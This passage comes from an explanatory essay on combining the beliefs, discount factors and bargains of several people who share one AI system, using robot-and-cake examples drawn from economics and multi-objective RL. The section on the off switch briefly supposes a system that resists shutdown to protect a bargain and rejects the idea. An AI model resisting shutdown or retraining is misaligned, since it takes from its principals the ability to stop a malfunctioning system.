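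Another solution is to keep the ordinary average but change the weights on people's beliefs. Before the report, Alice gave it a probability of 56% and Bob 24%. Updating equal weights in proportion to these predictions gives Alice a weight of 70% and Bob 30%, so the weighted average of their new probabilities is 75%. This is the same formula that Critch's rule applies to people's utilities. A robot could therefore trust Alice more about the facts because she predicts well, without giving her more cake. For a system that serves a household or the public, this is usually the better way to reward accuracy, because knowing more about the world doesn't make someone's interests more important.

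Neither kind of average works well when people have private information. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains a few white balls and many black ones. Suppose 10% are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer who knows this setup asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white, each will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Any average of their answers is 10%, but the observer can infer from the two answers that both balls were white and the total is certainly even.

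*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out a similar flaw in the restricted Pareto condition, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool the information for them.

Pivato and Tchouante argue more broadly that choosing the group's beliefs is a matter of evidence and weighting each person's welfare is a matter of ethics, and they see no reason to settle both with one theorem. Their own Pareto condition applies only to choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone almost agrees on, such as whether a digit many decimal places into an exact temperature reading is even. This condition still implies a weighted sum of utilities, but it lets the designers choose the robot's beliefs by other means.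 Separating the two questions makes sense for an AI that can gather far more evidence than its principals, though the designers then have to justify the beliefs they give it in some other way.

### Excluding bets but allowing shared risks

Requiring people to agree about the probabilities would exclude many useful deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but isn't willing to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30% but is willing to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above 1/6, and Agnes gains if it is above zero, so both would expect to gain even if they agreed on either estimate.

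Under *no-betting Pareto dominance*, one option beats another if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The company passes this test, while the cake bet and the oil bet fail.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove an equivalent test. A shared belief of this kind exists if and only if, for every set of weights on the people involved, the new option has a higher weighted sum than the old one in at least one possible circumstance. The cake bet fails this test with equal weights, because its weighted sum is 15 whether the cake is red or green, while the even split's is 20. Designers can run the test without knowing what anyone believes, which also gives people less opportunity to gain by misreporting their beliefs.

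The criterion keeps most of the ordinary Pareto condition, since a change counts as an improvement only if everyone affected wants it. But it doesn't rank every pair of options. The bet no longer beats the even split, and the even split doesn't beat the bet either, because both people prefer the bet. A robot would need another rule to choose between them. The test also allows the shared belief to lie outside the range of everyone's opinions. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by saying that if each person may be wrong, all of them may be. Gilboa and Samuelson's later *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* argues that the definition may be too narrow for people who do not reason with a single set of probabilities.

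The result also depends on what the principals would do without the bet. The two laboratories' race is a kind of duel, which both prefer only because each expects to win. If the first laboratory's design works with probability q, the race is worth 26q to the first and 26(1 − q) to the second. The shared system that settles the bet is worth 30q and 30(1 − q), so both are better off with it than with the race at any probability between 0 and 1. The same is not true of the bet compared with the even split. The comparison with the race is the strongest case for Critch's rule, but it requires the shared system to find out which design works, and that may be impossible if nobody builds both.

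### When the system knows more than its principals

Pitis objects that bet-settling leads to a socially worse result when the AI has better information than the people it serves, and suggests trying to unify those people's probabilities instead. Suppose the robot already has good evidence that the cake is 99% likely to be red. At that probability, the bet is worth 29.7 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. Bob accepts only because he doesn't know what the robot knows, and he would presumably refuse if it told him before he signed.

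The problem also arises without bets. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a shortcut is safe for the robot, but the robot's training data shows that taking it usually ends in a fall. Critch's rule evaluates each person's prospects by that person's own model, so the robot takes the shortcut. New observations can correct the mistake only if the principals' models treat them as evidence of danger. The robot's prior knowledge affects the decision only if someone adds it to those models.

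Using the robot's probabilities for everyone would solve both problems if they are better. The principals would need some way to check this, such as a record of the robot's forecasts on questions whose answers they later learned. Without such a check, whoever trained the robot could influence how the cake is divided by shaping the robot's beliefs.

### Would the principals still disagree?

Critch's theorem assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still keeps their own. A result by Robert Aumann (1976) makes this look doubtful. If two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

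In the urn example, once Alice and Bob hear each other's answer of 10%, each realises that the other drew a white ball, and both become certain that the total is even. Mongin notes that more complicated cases may take several rounds of announcements, and conjectures that no fixed number of rounds is enough for every case.

If Alice and Bob shared a prior, they could not each remain 90% sure of opposite colours after a full exchange of views. If they still disagree, either the exchange was incomplete, and more conversation would be better than a bet, or they began with different priors. Critch and Russell accept the second possibility and say it is enough that the parties have reached a persistent disagreement that the AI can't resolve.

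There is good evidence that such disagreements exist. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point to the large volume of trade in financial markets, which would be hard to explain if traders all shared a prior and learned from each other's offers. They also mention forecasts of climate change, which vary despite much shared scientific evidence. They see no accepted method that could show one side the correct probability of, for example, a war breaking out in the Middle East next year. Much of the financial trade may come from overconfidence or from a failure to consider what the other side knows, so it is better evidence that people disagree than that they would still disagree after careful discussion.

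If disagreement persists, overriding it requires each principal to accept a policy that looks worse by their own judgement. A principal may refuse to join at all, as the two laboratories did when the shared system offered an even split. But the principals can limit how much they would lose if they were wrong. For example, Alice and Bob could let the robot favour the better predictor with the daily cakes but not with the rent money.

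## What happens when the objectives discount the future differently?

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about every fact, but Alice cares mostly about today, while Bob cares about next week almost as much as about today. A robot that maximizes the sum of their utilities with fixed weights may then make a plan and abandon it the next morning, because the plan no longer maximizes the sum when it is recalculated with the same weights.

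Pitis demonstrates this with an agent that spends each day on one of two objectives, work or play. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
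| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, so the agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so the best plan is again to play for one day and then work. The agent never starts work and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

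Always playing is Pareto efficient, because no other plan gives the play objective as much as 1.00. But the agent gave work and play equal weights in order to compromise between them, and it got the result it would have chosen if work had a weight of zero.

### Why a single reward is not enough

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. In the work and play example, every day begins in the same state, so an agent with one Markovian reward and one discount factor always has a best policy that takes the same action every day. Such a reward can make the agent always work or always play, but it cannot rank playing once and then working above both of those policies.

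Pitis proves a general version of this result, using four conditions:

- Each objective's preferences, and the aggregate's, satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
- They are also *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the preference today between two plans for tomorrow is the same as the preference tomorrow.
- The aggregate is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is (Pareto indifference).
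- The method works for any combination of individual preferences, including ones with different discount factors, and every objective can affect the result.

No aggregate can meet all four if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof uses dynamic consistency and the expected-utility axioms to show that a plan's value is today's reward plus a discount factor times the plan's value from tomorrow. It also uses Harsanyi's theorem to show that the aggregate must use the same weights today and tomorrow.

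Suppose an agent is comparing two plans that start tomorrow, and it will do the same thing today under either one. The first plan is to play once and then always work. The second is a lottery with an even chance of always playing or always working. Under the play objective, both plans are worth 0.5. Under the work objective, the first is worth 2.7 and the lottery 1.5. The plans therefore differ only in work value, by 1.2. Work is discounted by 0.9 per step, so that difference is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 today, and the aggregate's discount factor must be 0.9.

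Now replace the lottery with one that has a 10% chance of always playing and a 90% chance of always working. This is worth 2.7 in work, the same as the plan, but only 0.1 in play, compared with the plan's 0.5. The gap of 0.4 is entirely in play, so it is worth 0.2 today. The aggregate's discount factor must therefore be 0.5, which contradicts the earlier value of 0.9.

If both objectives have the same discount factor, the contradiction disappears. The designers can add up the rewards with fixed weights, discount the total by the shared factor, and meet all the conditions with a Markovian reward. Pitis points out that earlier work on merging several tasks into one assumed equal discount factors without justification. He also asks whether there is an "objective" discount factor that designers should apply to everyone. Applying one would let designers use the fixed-weight sum again, but it would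 override what some principals want.

Averaging the discount factors does not work either. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0 and Bob's is 1, and the robot uses 0.5. It can give each of them utilities of 10, 10 and 10 over three days, or 11, 4 and 16. Alice counts only the first day, so she prefers the second plan by 11 to 10. Bob adds up all three days and prefers it by 31 to 30. The robot scores the first plan at 17.5 and the second at 17, so it chooses the plan they both like less.

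Jackson and Yariv prove that a group which uses a single discount factor and respects unanimous preferences must use the factor of one of its members. If everyone's factor is different, that member is a dictator. Majority voting does not help, because it can produce a cycle. Suppose Bob's sister has a discount factor of 0.5 and the robot can also offer 12, 4, 13. Alice and Bob prefer 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10. Alice and the sister prefer 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. But Bob and the sister prefer 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13.

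### Discounting the weights

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on history. Let R₁ and R₂ be today's rewards, V₁ and V₂ the values of the plan from tomorrow, and γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors. With weights w₁ and w₂, the plan is worth

w₁(R₁ + γ₁V₁) + w₂(R₂ + γ₂V₂).

Once today is over, R₁ and R₂ are fixed, and the agent can only affect w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. To carry on with the plan, it must therefore use w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ as its weights tomorrow. At every step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor.

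Changing the weights in this way stops the agent from procrastinating. On the first day both weights are 1, so play is worth 0.50 and work 0.30. On the second day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. On the third day work is worth about 0.24 and play about 0.13, and the ratio between them keeps growing. The agent therefore plays on the first day and works every day after that, as it planned.

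The solution satisfies all four conditions because the agent now compares only futures that follow the same history. Harsanyi's theorem still gives fixed weights for comparing those futures, but the weights can differ from one history to another. The agent needs only one extra number for each objective, updated at every step, rather than a memory of the whole history, which would quickly become unmanageable. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, it needs to track only the time, so it would work on the second day even if something had stopped it playing on the first.

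Only the ratio between the weights is determined. Designers can multiply them all by the same number without affecting the agent's choices from a given history, so they still have to choose the aggregate's discount factor. Pitis mentions using the highest individual factor, or making the weights add up to 1 at every step. He says the choice is a question of values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

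Economists had already derived the same rule for simpler problems. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) prove that a weighted sum of people's discounted utilities is consistent over time if and only if each person's weight is multiplied by their discount factor in every period. They also show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and applying them to each person's total utility since the start. The robot is therefore still following an agreement with fixed starting weights, as it is when the weights change with evidence.

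### What constant shares waste

Alice and Bob have a reason to trade if one is more patient than the other, but a robot that decides each day separately will miss the trade. Take the daily cakes again (30 for a whole one, 20 for half), and suppose that Alice's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. With equal weights that never change, the robot cuts every cake in half, which is worth 40 to Alice and 200 to Bob.

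The robot could instead give Alice all of the first cake, cut the next two in half, and give Bob every cake from then on. Alice would get 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 and Bob would get about 253, so both would be better off. A robot that starts with 70% of the weight on Alice and discounts the weights will choose this plan. Splitting every cake evenly is therefore inefficient, although each day's division is efficient on its own.

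*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies this pattern in a group that divides its income efficiently. Impatient members get larger shares early, and patient members get larger shares later. The group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted by how well each person tolerates changes in consumption. If people tolerate such changes better when they consume more, the patient members' rates get more weight over time, and the group's rate falls.

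In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, individual discount rates average 5% a year (a discount factor of about 0.95). The group's rate starts at 7.5%, because impatient people consume more at first, then falls to 5% after 20 years and 3% after 60. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everyone can commit to the whole plan at the start. Without that commitment, the impatient members would have good reason to demand a new division once they had used up their large early shares. A shared AI that kept to its starting weights could provide the commitment.

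### Must groups be inconsistent?

Jackson and Yariv conclude, more pessimistically, that a group which respects unanimity and has no dictator must be inconsistent over time. In their example, Constantine and Patience share a household and have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The household can give each of them 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. The discounted totals are 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so it takes the 10 today. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so it prefers to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv call this pattern *present bias* and prove that any weighted sum will produce it when people have the same utility function but different discount factors.

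Millner and Heal reply that this argument runs together three properties:

- *Time consistency*: if a plan is best today, continuing with it is best tomorrow.
- *Time invariance*: the ranking of future plans is the same whatever the date.
- *Stationarity*: adding the same extra day before two plans does not change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A person with a constant discount factor can have all three. A group whose members discount differently cannot be stationary unless one member is a dictator, so it must give up consistency or invariance. The procrastinator gives up consistency and keeps abandoning its plans. The agent that discounts its weights carries out its plans but gives up invariance, because it ranks the same future differently on different dates.

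The reply is correct, and it matters for Constantine and Patience. Suppose they decide today to wait for 15 the day after tomorrow rather than take 10 tomorrow. With equal weights tomorrow, they would change their minds and take the 10. With weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the totals tomorrow are still 13 for taking the 10 and 13.35 for waiting, so they wait. Jackson and Yariv's theorem therefore rules out a group with a single unchanging discounted utility function, but it doesn't rule out a group that sticks to its plans.

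The same distinction affects how to read their laboratory experiment. Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. Coloured tokens stood for different dates, and each group member had an exchange rate that imitated a discount factor. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. In the first choice, the earlier tokens were worth 105 cents to each of them, while the later tokens were worth 32 cents to the less patient member and 144 to the more patient one. The second choice moved both options a period later, which changed the values to 21 and 95 cents for the earlier tokens and 6 and 130 for the later ones. More than a third of the choosers took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second.

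Across all such pairs, 75% of the choosers were present-biased and only one was time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. The rest were future-biased or showed no single pattern. Random choices would almost never have produced so much present bias. About a third of the choosers acted as if they were maximising the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

Millner and Heal object that nobody in the experiment had to wait, or to reconsider a plan after its first period had passed. It is therefore good evidence that people's choices for a group are not stationary, but it doesn't show that people would abandon their plans. Someone who discounted the weights and kept to every plan could have made the same choices.

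Household data offer some support for changing weights. In a study of household spending cited by Millner and Heal, Adams and colleagues (2014) strongly rejected a model with a common discount factor and fixed weights. A model with different discount factors and changing weights fitted considerably better.

### Who rules the future?

If the weights are discounted, the most patient objective eventually determines the agent's decisions. In the work and play example, the ratio of play's weight to work's is multiplied by 5/9 every day, and after ten days it is below 0.3%. Even if a day of play earned 50 instead of 0.5, the agent would work every day from the tenth on. Small differences in patience have the same effect more slowly. If Alice's discount factor were 0.98 and Bob's 0.99, and they started with equal weights, Bob would get every cake from the seventieth day on.

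Whether this is unfair to Alice depends partly on what she received earlier. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner with time-invariant preferences would divide what remains equally, taking money from Bertha. Most people would probably say that Ada has had her share. That is a good argument for consistency when the same people are present throughout, but it would be less convincing if Ada had never received the larger early payments she was supposed to get because of her impatience.

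The argument is weaker for an AI that will serve several generations, because people born later never agreed to the original plan and may have received nothing from its early stages. In Millner and Heal's example, a country finds a large oil deposit, and the people alive in each period decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal predict that each generation will apply its own views afresh, but they do not argue that it should.

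Pitis calls the general problem a *first-period dictatorship*. If the agent is fully consistent, its preferences at the first step determine what it does forever, even if its principals later change their minds. Treating each period as a separate generation and giving every generation a positive weight hardly helps, because over an infinite future with bounded utilities, some finite number of early generations still determines everything.

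Another possibility is to ignore dates and choose the fixed daily routine with the best long-run average. In the work and play example, that routine is always working, which is worth 3.00 to the decision-maker on every day. But playing on only the first day would raise the value to 3.20 for the first decision-maker and leave every later one with 3.00, so always working is not Pareto efficient. Economists have proved that this conflict between Pareto efficiency and equal treatment of all generations is unavoidable in general.

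### Letting old preferences fade

Pitis proposes two compromises that rely on the first decision-maker caring very little about the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first decision-maker is already better off than under constant work, whatever happens afterwards. The agent could therefore follow a plan for a fixed number of steps and then reset the weights. In the example, it would play on the first day of each period.

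The other compromise, *historical discounting*, lets the influence of earlier preferences fade gradually. At each step the agent calculates

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × current weight,

where γᵢ is the objective's discount factor, γ is the aggregate's, and the current weight is what the objective would get if the agent started afresh. The number η lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent keeps to the original plan for ever, and at 0 it starts afresh at every step.

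Suppose η is 0.95 and γ is 0.9. On the second day, play's weight is 0.95 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.05, or about 0.58, while work's weight stays at 1. Play is then worth 0.29 and work 0.30, so the agent works. Play's weight eventually settles at about 0.11 instead of falling towards zero, so the agent could still choose play in the distant future if a day of it were valuable enough.

Pitis tests the method on a version of the example in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, a taste for occasional play replaces the original taste for play. Under the new taste, play earns 0.5 only after a long enough break, and the discount factor is 0.9. The last column of his results gives each plan's value according to the preferences at the first step.

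| η | Best plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

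With η at 0.95, the first decision-maker loses only about 1% of the best possible value, and the agent still comes to respect the new preferences. This trade-off is attractive, but the evidence for it is a calculation with two activities and invented numbers. The loss is small because the first decision-maker discounts the later steps heavily. A decision-maker with a discount factor close to 1 would lose more from a change of plan after 24 steps.

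The theory does not specify the right value of η. Alice and Bob would have to choose it when they set up the robot, so their preferences on the first day would still determine how quickly those preferences lose influence.

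## Can a compromise be renegotiated step by step without waste?

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on every probability and are equally patient, so only the rule for choosing a compromise is at issue. They still have to decide how much each bargain covers. They could agree on the robot's whole policy at the start, or make a new deal each morning over that day's options.

Suppose a robot serves Alice and Bob for two days. On the first day it can produce (10, 0) or (0, 2), where the first number is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's. On the second day it can produce (2, 0) or (0, 10). It may use lotteries, and both people get 0 on any day they don't agree. If they bargain afresh each day by the Nash product, the robot tosses a fair coin both times. On the first day, if p is the chance of (10, 0), the product is 10p × 2(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. The expected payoffs are then (5,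 1) on the first day and (1, 5) on the second, for a total of (6, 6). A robot that gives Alice and Bob equal weights throughout chooses (10, 0) and then (0, 10), for a total of (10, 10).

Each person's implied weight is 1 divided by their gain. On the first day Alice's weight is 1/5 and Bob's is 1, so the robot gives one unit for Bob the same weight as five for Alice. On the second day the weights are swapped. Bob could give up his share of the first day, losing 1 so that Alice gains 5, in exchange for Alice doing the same for him on the second. Each would be 4 better off overall, but neither morning's bargain covers both days.

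Other bargaining rules have the same problem. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives (6, 6) when applied day by day, and the egalitarian solution gives each person only about 3.3. All three rules select (10, 10) when applied to the two-day totals. Daily bargaining is harmless if the implied weights are the same every day, as when the robot brings home an identical cake each evening.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes similar waste in an agent that applies a non-linear rule separately in each state. The agent ends up with a policy that another available policy Pareto-dominates on average.

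### The dispute over the fungibility theorem

The supporting-weights result shows that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. In the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan uses this result to argue that anyone torn between several values has reason to choose one weighted sum of them and maximise it from then on.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that a procedure such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can pick an efficient option from every menu and still need different weights for different menus. No single weighted sum would then reproduce its choices. Another reader, kilobug, made the same point.

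Daily bargaining fits this description, since it picks an efficient lottery each day but uses weights of 1:5 and then 5:1. Nisan replied that someone who has a prior over the situations they will face, and can commit in advance, really faces only one situation, the choice of a policy. By that standard daily bargaining is inefficient. The same applies when chance decides which menu the robot will face, as with the possible visit from Bob's sister. If a fair coin decides, bargaining after the toss has an expected value of (3, 3), while equal weights have an expected value of (5, 5).

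Wei Dai answered, correctly, that the weights would still depend on the prior. Suppose the first menu has a probability of 90% instead of 50%. The Nash solution for the whole policy then gives Bob five times Alice's weight. The robot chooses (10, 0) from the first menu seven times in nine and always chooses (0, 10) from the second. This policy is worth 7 to Alice and 1.4 to Bob on average. A group that uses the Nash solution therefore does not maximise the same weighted sum under every prior. But the group has only one prior when it sets up its robot, and one set of weights is enough for every menu that may follow.

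The objection therefore holds when a procedure is judged one menu at a time, or when people can't foresee the menus or can't commit to a plan. It fails when people can choose a whole policy at the start. Nisan later added that a policy that is efficient under current beliefs may not have been efficient under earlier ones, and left open which beliefs to use. Principals who share a prior and update it consistently avoid this problem.

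Wei Dai also asked why anyone would calculate weights if they have to work out the bargain first. In the two-day example there is little point, because Alice and Bob could just write down the plan. But for a robot that will face thousands of menus, the weights are a compact way to carry out the plan. If Alice and Bob estimate the weights from a rough forecast, they may get a slightly different compromise from the one they wanted, but any positive weights still produce an efficient policy.

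### Keeping count of past gains

The designers could have the robot apply the Nash product to running totals of each person's gains instead of fixing the weights. Each person's weight is then one over their gain so far. If Alice has received 10 and Bob 2, another unit counts five times as much for Bob as for Alice. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses the same formula for people's shares of influence over a decision.

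A robot that follows this rule has to remember what each person has received. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair this week, it needs a record of who got their favourite in earlier weeks. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue more generally that fairness over time often depends on history, and that people may need to assess it during the process as well as at the end.

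Memory alone doesn't remove the waste. Suppose the robot tosses its coin on the first day and maximizes the product of the expected totals on the second. If Alice won the toss, the totals are (10, 0), so the robot chooses (0, 10) and they finish with (10, 10). If Bob won, the totals are (0, 2), and the product is highest when the robot chooses (2, 0) with a probability of 60%, for expected totals of (1.2, 6). Averaged over both outcomes of the toss, the expected totals are (5.6, 8). To reach (10, 10) for certain, the robot also has to take into account on the first day that Bob can get 10 on the second.

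A complete record of past gains may also be too large to use. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes discounting past gains so that the memory stays bounded however long the system runs. The designers would have to choose the discount rate carefully, because a robot that forgot everything overnight would go back to bargaining afresh each day.

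### Should the robot average or multiply first?

As in a single decision, the robot can apply the Nash product either before or after it averages over chance. In an example from Fan and colleagues, averaging first favours a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) over a guaranteed outcome that gives each person slightly less than 0.5. Multiplying first favours the guaranteed outcome, because one person gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the product is always 0.

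Fan and colleagues multiply first because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs, but Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step problem in which the gap is larger. An even mixture of two actions has a product of 25 if the agent averages before multiplying, but only 9 in any single run, while a third action always gives 16.

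Whether to multiply or average first depends on what the numbers measure. A reader of Nisan's post imagined a person who needs both food and water and can have 1,000 units of one or 100 of each. A coin toss between 1,000 of food and 1,000 of water gives more of both on average, but the person survives for about one day instead of about 100. Multiplying first is clearly better here, because the product is zero whichever way the coin lands. Nisan replied that the theorem covers only values whose expected amount someone wants to raise while the others stay fixed, and food doesn't qualify because more of it doesn't help a person without water. Alice's and Bob's utilities do qualify, because they already describe how much each person likes a gamble, and this favours averaging first for principals.

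A third method is to apply the formula at every step and add up the results, which is what daily bargaining does. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that all three methods lead to the same policy if the formula is a weighted sum, but can lead to different policies otherwise. Scoring each step separately suits harms that happen all at once. For example, the risk of injury in a car rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one heavy crash. Mertens and colleagues also describe workers exposed to a toxic substance, for whom the daily dose, the monthly total and the long-run average can all matter. They argue that existing methods deal with only one of these timescales at a time.

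The order of averaging and multiplying also determines how much the agent must remember. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, chance gives one of n people a reward of 1, and the agent then chooses one person to leave out while everyone else gets 1. An agent that remembers who was lucky can leave that person out, so everyone ends with 1 and the product is 1. An agent without memory guesses right only one time in n. After a wrong guess somebody has 0, which makes the product 0, so the average product is 1/n. But if this agent leaves someone out at random, each person's expected total is still 1, so a designer who averages before multiplying would rate the two agents equally.

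Averaging first instead requires the robot to keep to its original plan, like the couple who remembered why they had chosen Atlanta. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that an objective that cannot be broken down step by step is time-inconsistent, and the decision-maker must commit to its best policy in advance.

### Can agents learn such policies?

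Fan and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is computationally hard if the agent multiplies first. In their proof, each state represents an indivisible item and each action a choice of who receives it, so finding the best policy means finding the division with the highest Nash product. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case. An efficient method does exist if the agent averages first.

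Their own algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, stores an estimate of each person's future rewards after each action. It adds these to what each person has already received and picks the action with the highest Nash product. It would find (10, 10) in the two-day example, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because it estimates the future as if everyone were starting from zero. If the second day offered (11, 0) instead of (2, 0), and the robot could not use lotteries, the algorithm would slightly prefer (11, 0) when considering the second day alone. It would plan for that, choose (0, 2) on the first day and finish with (11, 2) instead of (10, 10).

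The algorithm did better in tests than this example might suggest. One environment was a grid on which a taxi carried passengers along several routes, and each route counted as a person. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest average Nash score. With a weighted sum, the taxi completed the most deliveries but had the lowest Nash score, even under the best weights the researchers could find, because it kept to the easy routes. In a second environment, an agent collected gold, gems and swords. With a weighted sum, it neglected swords, and when the researchers raised the value of swords, it neglected gems instead. With Welfare Q-Learning, it collected a similar mix both times.

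These results show a weakness only in weights that lack a rule for ties. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) reports a proof by White (1982) that, without lotteries, policies that vary over time can Pareto-dominate the best policies that stay fixed. In the taxi test, an agent that switched between single-route policies every 227 steps did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning. It did worse at collecting resources, because it ignored nearby resources of other kinds while pursuing one.

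Kim and colleagues train agents only from recorded data. An earlier method, *FairDICE* (2025), could only average first. Their method can also multiply first, by rewarding each step with the increase it causes in the logarithm of each party's total. In a taxi test with two groups of passengers, the agent that multiplied first served both groups in every run. The agent that averaged first served only one group in each run, chosen at random. When group 1 had already been served three times, the agent that multiplied first switched to group 2, while the other continued with group 1. In a maze, averaging first produced higher average rewards but much more variation between runs. These tests were all small simulations, but they show that the order changes what an agent does.

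### What if somebody can leave?

After the first day of the (10, 10) plan, Alice has received her 10 and expects nothing more. Suppose either person can stop the robot in the morning and demand a new bargain. A new bargain on the second day would be worth 1 to Alice, so she will stay with the plan only if it gives her at least that much. With equal weights, the robot chooses (0, 10), which gives her nothing. If it raises Alice's weight to five times Bob's, the two options tie, and it can choose between them with a coin toss, which is worth exactly 1 to her. Any higher weight would give her more than she needs to stay.

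Economists call this situation *limited commitment*. In a model by Narayana Kocherlakota (1996), two people with uncertain incomes insure each other, but either can walk away and live on their own income. Someone who has just had a good year is tempted to leave, and an efficient arrangement raises that person's weight just enough to prevent it. The new weights stay until someone is again about to leave. Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon developed a general method for calculating such arrangements. Their method adds each increase to the party's starting weight. This disturbs the agreement much less than bargaining afresh, which resets the weights every time.

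Even the adjusted plan may fail, because it gives Alice 11 and Bob 5, while Bob can get 6 by insisting on a fresh bargain each day. If he foresees what will happen on the second day, he will refuse to give way on the first. Any plan that gives Alice at least 1 on the second day and Bob at least 6 in total leaves Alice with at most 6. The best they can do is then (6, 6), which loses the whole gain from trade.

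A longer relationship can restore the gain. Suppose the two kinds of day alternate forever, and if either person breaks the deal, both return permanently to daily bargaining. On a day when the plan gives Alice nothing, keeping to it brings her 0 today and 10 tomorrow, while breaking it brings her 1 today and 5 tomorrow. The same comparison repeats every two days, so with a discount factor of γ, she keeps to the plan if 10γ is at least 1 + 5γ, which means γ must be at least 0.2. But if both know which day will be the last, the deal fails. Whoever is due to give way that day will refuse, so the other person has no reason to give way the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

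Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, study a planner whose partner quits as soon as the partner's expected utility from continuing becomes negative. They give an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of steps is finite. But their planner can commit to a policy, so the result doesn't cover two principals who can both pull out.

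### Who controls the off switch?

The principals of a shared AI system may be able to shut it down or retrain it, so Desai and colleagues tracked what the losing principal could still expect in their frozen-lake experiment. If shutting down the robot on the second day leaves both people with nothing, Alice gains nothing by doing it, and her threat to do so works only if Bob believes her. But if she can retrain the robot on her own, she can make it choose (2, 0). Requiring both principals to approve any retraining therefore protects the agreement more than removing either one's off switch.

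A system that resists shutdown to protect a bargain would be a poor solution, because the principals also need to be able to shut it down if it malfunctions. Alice could instead leave a deposit worth more than 1 to her, which Bob would receive if she stopped the robot just to get a better deal. Somebody would then have to judge her reasons, and fear of losing the deposit might make her hesitate when the robot was dangerous.

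With three or more principals, there may be no division that everyone will keep to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of three parties, any two of whom can secure one unit of value without the third. All three together can also secure only one unit. To keep any pair from leaving, every pair must receive at least one unit between them, which requires a total of at least 1.5. If three nations shared an AI system on these terms, two of them could always do better by leaving the third out. An equal division would hold only if including the third nation raised the total to 1.5 or more.

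## How are several rewards combined when language models are trained, and does it work?

Developers who train a language model on several criteria usually score each answer on each one, such as accuracy, length and format, and train the model to increase a sum of the scores with fixed weights. The scores may come from reward models fitted to pooled human comparisons, or from simple rules, such as checking whether a maths answer matches the reference.

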